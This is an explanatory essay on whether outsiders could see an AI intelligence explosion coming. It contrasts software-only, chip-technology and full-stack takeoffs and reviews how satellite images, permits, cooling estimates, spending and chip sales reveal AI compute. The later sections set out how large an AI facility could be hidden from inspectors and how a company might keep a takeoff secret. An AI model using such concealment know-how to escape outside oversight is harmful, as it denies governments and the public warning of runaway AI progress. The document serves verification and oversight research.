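# Would outsiders see an AI takeoff coming? Physical construction and hidden software progress as warning signs

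## What kinds of takeoff are there, and why might one be easier to see than another?

An AI takeoff, which many writers call an "intelligence explosion", is a period in which AI increasingly drives its own improvement and capabilities rise much faster than before. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) offer a rough measure: advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They call a precise operational definition tricky and leave it to future work, but without one, a takeoff is harder to detect from outside.

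A takeoff could happen in more than one way. AI might design better chips and help build more chip factories, data centers and power plants, giving its successors more computing power. Or it might find better ways to use chips that a company already owns. Outsiders can see large construction projects in permits, company accounts and satellite images, but they may not see better software until the company releases a product. How much warning the public or a government would get therefore depends a good deal on which kind of takeoff occurs.

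Compute is the computing power of AI chips, or the total calculation done with it. Developers need it to train a model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, and to run the model afterwards. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a new training method reaches the same performance with a third of the calculation, effective compute triples without any new chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, put the growth of compute in the largest training runs at about 4.5 times a year since 2010, and the gain from better algorithms at about 3 times a year. Together, these increased effective training compute more than tenfold a year. Algorithms accounted for about two-fifths of that growth, measured in powers of ten. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite an informal estimate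 by Anthropic of a further threefold yearly gain from improvements made after the main training run, which would raise software's share above half.

### The three feedback loops

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), separate three feedback loops through which better AI could lead to better AI. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

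In the software loop, AI takes over the research and engineering work inside an AI company. It devises training algorithms, writes code, generates training data and finds ways to get better results from finished models. The company uses this work to train a better model, then gives that model the same tasks. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Further training of an existing model, called fine-tuning, takes much less time.

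In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print their circuits. The same number of factories then produces chips with more computing power, AI running on those chips becomes more capable, and that AI does the next round of chip research. Bringing a new technology into the factories takes months, and producing enough chips takes many more. The delay depends on the type of advance. Factories can often start making a new Nvidia design immediately, but they can't use an advance from ASML until the new machines have been built and installed.

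In the chip production loop, robots do the physical labour of mining and transporting raw materials and building and operating chip factories (fabs). A new fab takes years to build. More fabs make more chips, which support more and better AI, which designs better robots.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time it takes to complete one round of such a loop its generation time, and argues that modellers have neglected it. Ord proves that capability can grow without limit in a finite period only if the generation time shrinks toward zero, which seems highly unlikely for anything that involves training runs or factories. But growth can still be faster than exponential, because each round may bring a larger gain than the last. A loop with a generation time of three months could complete four rounds between annual reports.

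An example in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) shows how much a delay can matter. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. Because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, the reaction took two minutes to double. Without that delay, the same multiplication would have doubled it every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky does not offer the reactor as evidence about AI, but the arithmetic applies to any feedback process, so whether anyone has time to step in depends on the delay as much as on the gain per cycle.

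Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can observe their own workflows and generate the data needed to automate them. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on know-how that specialists outside the AI companies pass on to apprentices. Chip production would come last, since it needs advanced robotics, where progress has been relatively slow. Each feedback loop would keep running when the next one starts, so Forethought distinguishes three kinds of takeoff: a software-only takeoff, an "AI-technology" takeoff that also needs the chip technology loop, and a full-stack takeoff that needs all three loops. These takeoffs could follow one another, or only one or two might happen, or none. The delays between them could also change, since AI that has already improved a great deal might find quicker ways to build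 a fab.

### How strong are the loops, and how far could they run?

Automating a field of research speeds it up at first, but the effect may fade as good ideas get harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating only if doubling the inputs to a feedback loop more than doubles its output. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before because it can draw on more than twice the effort.

Forethought gives the software loop about a 50% chance of passing this test by itself. This figure rests on an estimate that each doubling of research effort yields 1.2 doublings of software efficiency, with a range from 0.4, which is clearly too little to pass, to 3.6, which is far more than enough. The chip technology loop gets about 65%. Historically, each doubling of research inputs produced about five doublings in computing power per dollar, but those inputs included equipment as well as thinking, and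 chips are getting closer to physical limits. The chip production loop gets about 80%, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design raises the return further, unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

These odds are judgments more than measurements. The companion essay, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, gives only qualitative reasoning for them and refers to forthcoming mathematical work. The odds also assume full automation of the relevant work and leave out regulation and conflict, so 80% is not the probability that a robot-driven takeoff will happen.

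*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model in which advances in one field raise productivity in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation where software research is fully automated and other sectors are only 5% automated, growth becomes explosive within six years. This complicates the division into types, because such a takeoff would draw on the wider economy even though most of the automation would be inside AI companies.

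Forethought also estimates how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) each loop could add to effective compute before reaching physical limits.

- Software has room for about 12 orders of magnitude. Five of them come from a comparison: training an AI at the level of the best humans might take 10^29 calculations, against roughly 10^24 for a human being's own learning. The other seven are a guess at how far software could go beyond the efficiency of the brain.
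- Chip technology has room for about 6, of which only 2 lie within the present way of making chips. The rest would require chips to approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics demands for ordinary (irreversible) computation.
- Chip production has room for about 5 using energy captured on Earth, and for another 9 if solar collectors in space captured the sun's entire output.

The table combines these estimates for each kind of takeoff.

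| Takeoff | Loops involved | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software-only | Software | About three months | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months | About 75% | About 18 orders of magnitude |
| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | Years | About 90% | About 23 orders of magnitude on Earth |

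Forethought calls its odds and limits "very rough", and the software limit is arguably the weakest of these estimates, since no physical law underlies the seven orders of magnitude beyond the brain. But even a large error would leave room for a great deal of change. Forethought estimates that 12 orders of magnitude equal about four jumps the size of the one between the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. If the true figure were a quarter of the estimate, one such jump could still happen without any new chips.

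### Who would control each kind of takeoff?

Whoever owns the most AI chips and the best algorithms when a software-only takeoff begins would control it. Forethought considers the United States the most likely place, because most AI compute and most leading developers are there, and warns that power could become concentrated in one country or even one company. An AI-technology takeoff would give indirect influence to the chip supply chain, and so to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack takeoff would also depend on mining, construction and energy production, so countries that can expand their industry quickly and regulate it lightly, such as China and the Gulf states, would be more likely to play a large part.

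Control affects visibility because anyone whose cooperation a project needs usually learns something about it. A chip manufacturer sees the designs it will print, and a utility knows how much power a customer has ordered. But outsiders may still not find out, because an authoritarian government could involve thousands of firms in an industrial build-up and forbid them to talk about its purpose.

### One machine or many services?

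The idea of a takeoff goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine than itself, which would make it "the last invention that man need ever make". Good did not say in that passage where the parts for the better machine would come from.

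In 2013, Yudkowsky described several takeoff scenarios. In the fastest, an AI improves by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing access to more hardware, "without the need to build new chip factories first". In a slower one, which he tentatively attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, the world economy as a whole contributes most of the progress in AI, and people have some chance to react.

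In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes AI research as a set of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better model architectures and designing chips, none of which requires an AI that can do everything. As tools take over one task after another, the research system as a whole speeds up. Drexler rejects the picture of a single self-improving machine. He describes research and development as a transparent process whose component tasks people can inspect, and lists its automation as a leading indicator of faster progress. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, written after large language models arrived, judges that the abstract model fitted actual AI development quite well.

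But research may be spread over many AI services and still take place entirely within one company, where outsiders may not be able to inspect it. Drexler's account would help outsiders only where services cross company boundaries, for example where a developer pays another firm to test its models. Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use the relevant AI systems internally, and conclude that a substantial part of AI research could become automated "without external visibility".

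### The visibility argument

The case for expecting one kind of takeoff to be easier to see than another rests on four premises, each of which needs testing.

1. Takeoffs that rely on the physical loops require land, electricity, suppliers and money from many parties.
2. This activity leaves traces that outsiders can find, and the traces appear well before the new capabilities.
3. A software-only takeoff requires only chips that are already installed and the knowledge of a few people.
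4. The company can keep that knowledge to itself for as long as the takeoff lasts.

If all four hold, outsiders would have years of warning before a full-stack takeoff and perhaps none before a software-only one. An AI-technology takeoff falls in between. Existing fabs could make the new chips, so satellite images might show nothing unusual, but staff at several companies in several countries would know that chip designs were improving remarkably fast.

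Fabs and power plants clearly need land and suppliers, but outsiders might misread the traces they leave. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that companies would build most of the data centers before a takeoff began. A data center that serves weak models to consumers also looks much like one that runs powerful AI researchers for internal use. Observers can estimate a data center's capacity without learning what its chips are doing.

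Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that software improvements might greatly raise performance on hardware already in place, though sceptics often focus on how fast AI could produce better hardware. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of some 20 million human researchers on existing hardware, with a possible tenfold error in either direction. They divide the roughly 10^13 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) that OpenAI can generate per day by the 500,000 or so that an AI model uses on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. However, they assume that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems. A workforce of that size could still run short of compute for its experiments.

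The most speculative part of the argument is whether a company could keep a takeoff secret. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* argues that AI workers would keep secrets better than human ones because a company can monitor everything they write, erase their memories and prevent them from contacting anyone. The post also lists reasons a takeoff might not stay secret, including foreign spies, leaks by employees, the need to raise capital and the possibility that training a strong model requires contact with customers. Its author considers a secret takeoff "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI systems that companies use internally, is more pessimistic. It argues that without sufficient detection and monitoring, runaway progress would probably go unnoticed, and society would have little time to respond if it became a threat.

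Whether outsiders would see a takeoff also depends on who counts as an outsider. Many of the AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected leading companies to keep their most capable models internal, by which they generally meant withholding them from the public and customers, but not necessarily from government agencies. A takeoff could therefore be hidden from voters while some officials knew about it.

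The public has to rely on released products, company statements, journalism and commercial satellite images. Investors can ask for more, because a company that wants billions of dollars has to give them some reason to believe in it, though revenue from older models might be enough. Governments can require reports and carry out inspections if the law allows it. Intelligence agencies have informants and intercepted communications, but may be unable to publish what they learn. Company staff are closest to the evidence, but confidentiality agreements restrict what they can say, and fewer of them may have a full view once AI does most of the research. After years of exaggerated claims about AI, people might also not believe an employee who announced on social media that a takeoff had begun. One commenter on the forum post thought that a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of a model doing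 research by itself or a lot of internal correspondence.

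## What can outsiders learn from chips, data centers and spending?

Outsiders can learn some things about AI companies without an employee coming forward. Data centers take up land, draw electricity and need permits, and the listed companies that build them or supply their chips report spending and sales to investors. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, combines this evidence in a public database that now covers 96 AI data centers. Together they have 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, which is the power available to the computing equipment. With cooling and other overheads, the sites can draw 19.6 GW, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

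Outsiders would look first to chips, data centers and spending for evidence of a full-stack takeoff. This evidence also matters for a software-only takeoff, because it shows roughly how much computing power is already available to run one.

### Finding the sites

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the search for data centers usually starts with company announcements, news stories, commercial databases and social media posts, which sometimes give only a town or county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers looked through images of the county, found large buildings on freshly cleared land and matched them to an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. Looking for one site can also reveal others, as when a search for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, turned up sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

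From above, a data center can look much like a warehouse or a factory. Three features in combination set it apart:

- Cooling equipment. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling units usually stand on the roof or around the building. Most are rectangular, with fans on top.
- Backup generators. These are usually diesel-powered and stand in rows beside the building.
- A substation, which connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is usually an open grey slab covered with boxes and cables, while in China it often sits inside a building of its own.

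The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide by a trained imagery analyst, says that a building the size of a data center with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. A substation next door may serve other customers.

Permits provide details that the images don't show. A data center normally needs an air quality permit because its diesel generators pollute the air, and the application lists the number and capacity of the generators. Many applications also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Operators often install enough generators to carry the whole site at peak load, but this is becoming less common at the largest AI data centers, so permits for those sites may understate how much power they need. Some local governments don't publish permits online.

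Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten metres, enough to see land clearing and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit takes commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. A newspaper or a small research group can therefore afford to watch a few sites closely, but not to photograph a continent every week.

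### From fans to power, chips and cost

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment gives an idea of how much power the computers can use. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Given the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and its floor area, the model estimates how much heat the unit can remove. Two formulas then give the power of the site:

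- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the site's total power capacity divided by its IT power. When they lack better information, the researchers assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

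One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model's estimate of their total capacity, based on the number and size of the fans, is 210.5 megawatts (MW), or about 30 MW per tower. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute equal one cooling tower ton, or 4,396 watts of heat. The permitted flow therefore equals 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, less than 1% above the model's estimate.

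Cooling capacity is between IT power and total facility power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the IT power of the Omaha building would be between about 175 and 210 MW.

To get from power to chips, the researchers need to know what kind of chip is inside. Sometimes the company has disclosed it. Otherwise they infer it from what the owner was buying about one quarter before the building opened. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, for example, they assume a mix of two recent generations of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Then:

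- Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)
- H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

One overhead covers the other parts of a server, such as memory and ordinary processors, and the other covers equipment outside the AI servers. With both included, each watt of AI chip power from companies other than Nvidia requires 1.74 watts of IT power. The last number is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, the format that most leading developers probably use for training.

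A data center's total cost can be estimated with a simple rule of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Of this, $26 billion pays for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. By this rule, the Omaha building would cost roughly $7 billion to $8 billion in total if Google filled it with AI hardware. Actual costs vary with the hardware, the negotiated price, local wages and tax breaks, so the rule works better for a company's whole fleet than for one building.

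### How accurate are the estimates?

A cooling unit's real capacity could be double or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, but Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where the researchers learned the true cooling capacity, their estimates were almost exactly right. Where they had another figure to compare with, such as power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. These comparisons make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the researchers had adjusted it using the same reference data. They more cautiously say that 80% of power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, the true value would usually be between about 70 and 140 MW.

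The largest errors come from misidentifying the equipment. When the researchers applied their cooling tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat. Independent sources help catch such mistakes. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the researchers settled on 147.

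Outsiders can also use images to correct what companies claim. Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures of its new data center in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with images of the site. Parts of the foundations were still missing on April 3, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but an investor or rival government relying on the press release would have thought the project was months further along than it was.

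Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, but photographs taken from a hired aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The same guide estimated the capacity of a new substation at the site at about 150 MW by comparing it with a similar one whose capacity the local utility had published. The utility's own plans gave the same figure.

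Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing power, argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they draw. The federation's guide accepts that the images cannot show chips inside a building, but defends using them to verify construction and broadly estimate capacity. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the estimates of computing power also need other sources.

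### A test case in China

Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, has a data center campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the campus's computing power from satellite images and public documents. The campus has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power for their size as the industry average, so they need much more cooling. The buildings in the North zone have so few cooling towers that they are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. That leaves four buildings in the other two zones, with enough cooling in total to support 286 MW of IT power.

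The researchers also looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when an object moves while a satellite is recording one colour after another. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the database entry for the site, dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and the opening of the first three AI buildings to June 2025, May 2026 and August 2026. Cars parked outside helped to date the second opening. The best evidence for the fourth building was a local government announcement that the completion paperwork had gone through in September 2026, and the entry adds three months for installing the servers.

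Cooling capacity gave only an upper limit of 286 MW. According to local reports, about 76% of the racks in the Horinger area were occupied, which lowers the estimate to about 216 MW. Leaving out the fourth building lowers it further, to 170 MW. Cottier and Bye inferred the chip types from estimates of what Huawei had been selling four months before each building opened, which gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. They estimate the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, even though the researchers knew exactly where the buildings were and had several high-resolution images of them.

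Even so, the result is precise enough for some purposes. Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power, and no plausible error in the Horinger estimate would close that gap. The comparison also shows that electrical power can be a misleading measure of computing power. The table uses Epoch AI's current figures and figures for two Chinese sites, including one from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. The last column is the ratio of the other two.

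| Site | Country | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | United States | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | United States | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | United States | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | United States | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Bayin Ulanqab (VNET) | China | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
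| Horinger (Huawei) | China | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most electrical power but ranks third in computing power. Horinger, in China, has 18% of the electrical power of Colossus 2 but 7% of its computing power. Someone who estimated a country's computing power by counting cooling towers, without knowing which chips the country could make or buy, might overestimate it by a factor of two or more.

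### How much do the researchers miss?

When the database opened in November 2025, it covered 13 large American sites with about 15% of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the worldwide total, and by December 3 the estimate had risen to 46%. The 90% confidence interval for the latest figure is 30% to 79%, so between 21% and 70% of the world's AI computing power could be at sites outside the database.

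Not all of that is obscure. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. China is a bigger problem. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of the same data, notes that only three of the 86 sites in September were Chinese and attributes this to the limits of what open sources can verify.

Small sites are harder to find everywhere. Those below about 100 MW attract less news coverage, and some occupy ordinary commercial buildings in cities. A single small site can still hold a lot of computing power. At the density of Colossus 2, about 70 MW would be enough to match Horinger. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centers from images alone if they did not know where to look, because many of the buildings are too generic. (Deliberate concealment would make this harder still.)

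The cooling model doesn't work for some large sites. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans on the outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. The researchers can recognise the building by its shape but can't estimate its power by counting cooling units. They expect the design to become less practical as AI servers pack more power into the same space.

### Spending and chip sales

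Company accounts include spending on buildings that nobody has photographed. Arnold (2026), an analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF, expected the 14 largest listed data center operators to spend nearly $750 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from just under $450 billion the year before. By October, four companies alone planned to spend almost that much: about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta, as Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). At $38 billion per gigawatt, $750 billion would buy about 20 GW of IT power, more than all 96 sites in the database have now. The true figure must be lower, since these companies also spend on things like Amazon's warehouses.

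Spending on this scale also shows up in national statistics. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its share before the boom. It also includes a projection from June that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings, which would give lenders and investors more reason to ask what the money is for.

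Spending commitments reach further into the future. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in commitments by the same five companies as of late October 2026, The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total can't be reliably converted into gigawatts because it includes energy contracts, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

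Outsiders can also see some of what AI developers themselves spend. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A securities filing in November also disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Adding these commitments to Bloomberg's total would probably count some data centers twice, because Anthropic rents most of its computing power from cloud companies.

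Chip sales provide another check, since even an unknown data center needs chips. Epoch AI estimates sales from financial reports and company disclosures, and uses customs data to trace where the chips went. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, by these estimates, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

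The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

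These figures might give outsiders a first sign of the chip technology loop, in which AI designs better chips for the same factories to make, though ordinary progress can look similar for a while. Josh You calculates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, and that their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the newer chips were more powerful. One such quarter is weak evidence of this loop, but several generations in a row with unusually large gains would be harder to explain without a change in how companies design chips.

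Counting H100-equivalents can also miss progress in hardware, because how fast a chip runs a finished model depends on more than its peak operations per second. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the sales data with an index of how well different chips run models. The world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while raw computing power grew by a factor of 2.6. Anyone who used raw computing power to estimate how many AI researchers the world's chips could run would have underestimated the year's growth by a factor of about 1.8.

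### Who uses the chips, and for what?

The owner of a data center is often not the company whose models run there. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and they rented much of it to others. Epoch's database lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceX, a direct competitor. Rental agreements for particular sites are often secret. For Bayin Ulanqab, which may have more computing power than any other site in China, the database lists the owner and user of the chips only as "possibly" ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

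Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers had at the end of 2025, wherever the chips were. It puts OpenAI first with 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Google DeepMind second with 1.6 million. DeepMind's range runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. OpenAI has disclosed its total capacity in electrical power, which was about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To convert these figures into chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. SpaceX has the narrowest range, 551,000 to 700,000, and is the one company whose chips the researchers count from its own data centers. But it has since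 begun renting out capacity to Anthropic and Google, so outsiders can now learn less about its own use from its data centers.

Even when outsiders know who is using the chips, they usually don't know what the chips are being used for. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia and use them to serve users rather than for training. Satellite images could not have revealed this plan. Outsiders learn how OpenAI uses its chips from similar sources. Reported figures suggest that in 2025 it used about half of its computing power for research and training and half to serve users. In 2024, according to media reports analysed by Epoch AI, most of its computing power went to experiments.

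How a company divides its chips between research and serving users matters more for a software-only takeoff than the size of any building. If a company with an even split moved a tenth of all its chips from serving users to research, it would have a fifth more computing power for research. Customers might notice slower service or tighter usage limits, but the company would need no permit, new chips or extra cooling towers. It could also draw on spare capacity, since AI data centers typically average 60% to 80% of the power available to them. Thermal images might eventually show changes in load. In March 2026, the British company SatVu launched a satellite that can measure heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, which the Federation of American Scientists considers fine enough to pick out useful features of a data center. But a busy chip gives off heat whether it is serving customers or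 testing a new training method.

Better software may leave no physical trace. If a developer tripled its effective compute with a better training method, the database would still list the same buildings, with the same power and number of H100-equivalents.

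## Could a large AI facility be hidden?

Since better software may leave no physical trace, outsiders need to know at least where the computing power is and who controls it. Whether a facility can be hidden depends mostly on its size. Searchers would probably find an ordinary data center that draws 100 MW and miss one that draws 1 MW. They can also count the chips that factories have made and try to trace them. In principle this works for sites of any size, but smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China despite American efforts to stop them.

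### Why the signs fade with size

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well inspectors could find AI chips that a country had failed to declare under an international agreement. It estimates that the detection limit for satellite images, the smallest facility they would reliably reveal, is about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide the site. Such a facility draws about 10 MW, roughly 1% of the IT power of Colossus 2.

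How large an AI facility can be hidden depends on its cooling. A 10 MW facility normally has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are only economical above about 5 to 10 MW, but its chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. A row of large towers looks odd beside a building that small, because in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Smaller AI facilities use the same cooling equipment as ordinary businesses.

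| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling equipment | Who else uses it | Data centers at least this large, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of American commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

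The counts in the last column are based on a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who warned that their figure for the largest sites was probably too low. The smallest facility in the table would fit inside a 12-metre shipping container.

Electricity records also become less useful as facilities get smaller. AI chips draw power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility would notice a steady load of 10 MW, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines have steady loads too. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A 0.1 MW AI facility would be one of millions of mid-size commercial customers. A foreign searcher would also need the utility's help to see the records.

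Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but they too can photograph only the outside of a building, and a country can close its airspace to them. Vibration sensors can help identify underground facilities, but they have to be close by, so searchers can use them only to check a place they already suspect. Combining methods helps more than improving any single one, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still have unusual electricity use.

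The limit is on power and heat, so the amount of computing power it allows depends on the chips. 10 MW of IT power supports about 12,000 H100-equivalents at the computing density of Colossus 2, and about 4,800 at that of Huawei's campus in Horinger. As chips become more efficient, a site too small to find will be able to hold more computing power.

### How good is the evidence for the limit?

Much of the evidence comes from a program that Joshua Clymer released in 2025 to recognise data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every facility above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the two smallest was a university computing cluster.

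Four misses are too few to show how well the program detects small sites in general. A program that could find half of them would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of larger sites. If there were 30, for example, finding them all would still be compatible with a miss rate of about one in ten.

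Any test of this kind is also limited to data centers that somebody has already found, so any sites that are unusually hard to recognise are less likely to be in the sample.

Searching a whole country is also harder than sorting a set of test images. A program that wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand would produce a thousand false alarms per million buildings, and someone would have to check them all. This may explain why the Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centers from images alone, while Koopmanschap and Barten call satellite detection reliable above 10 MW. They recommend using satellites as a first filter and confirming the results with other evidence.

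Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on a single analysis. They think it shows that a 10 MW site can be detected, but not how small a site a determined searcher could find. Intelligence agencies may also do better than public researchers.

### What if the owner tries to hide it?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if an owner were actively hiding a site, nobody could rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The top of that range is somewhat more than Horinger's estimated 81,000. They consider a facility of 100,000 difficult but not impossible to conceal, and say the uncertainty is large. Researchers have no good way to measure how often concealment succeeds, because they can study only the attempts that failed.

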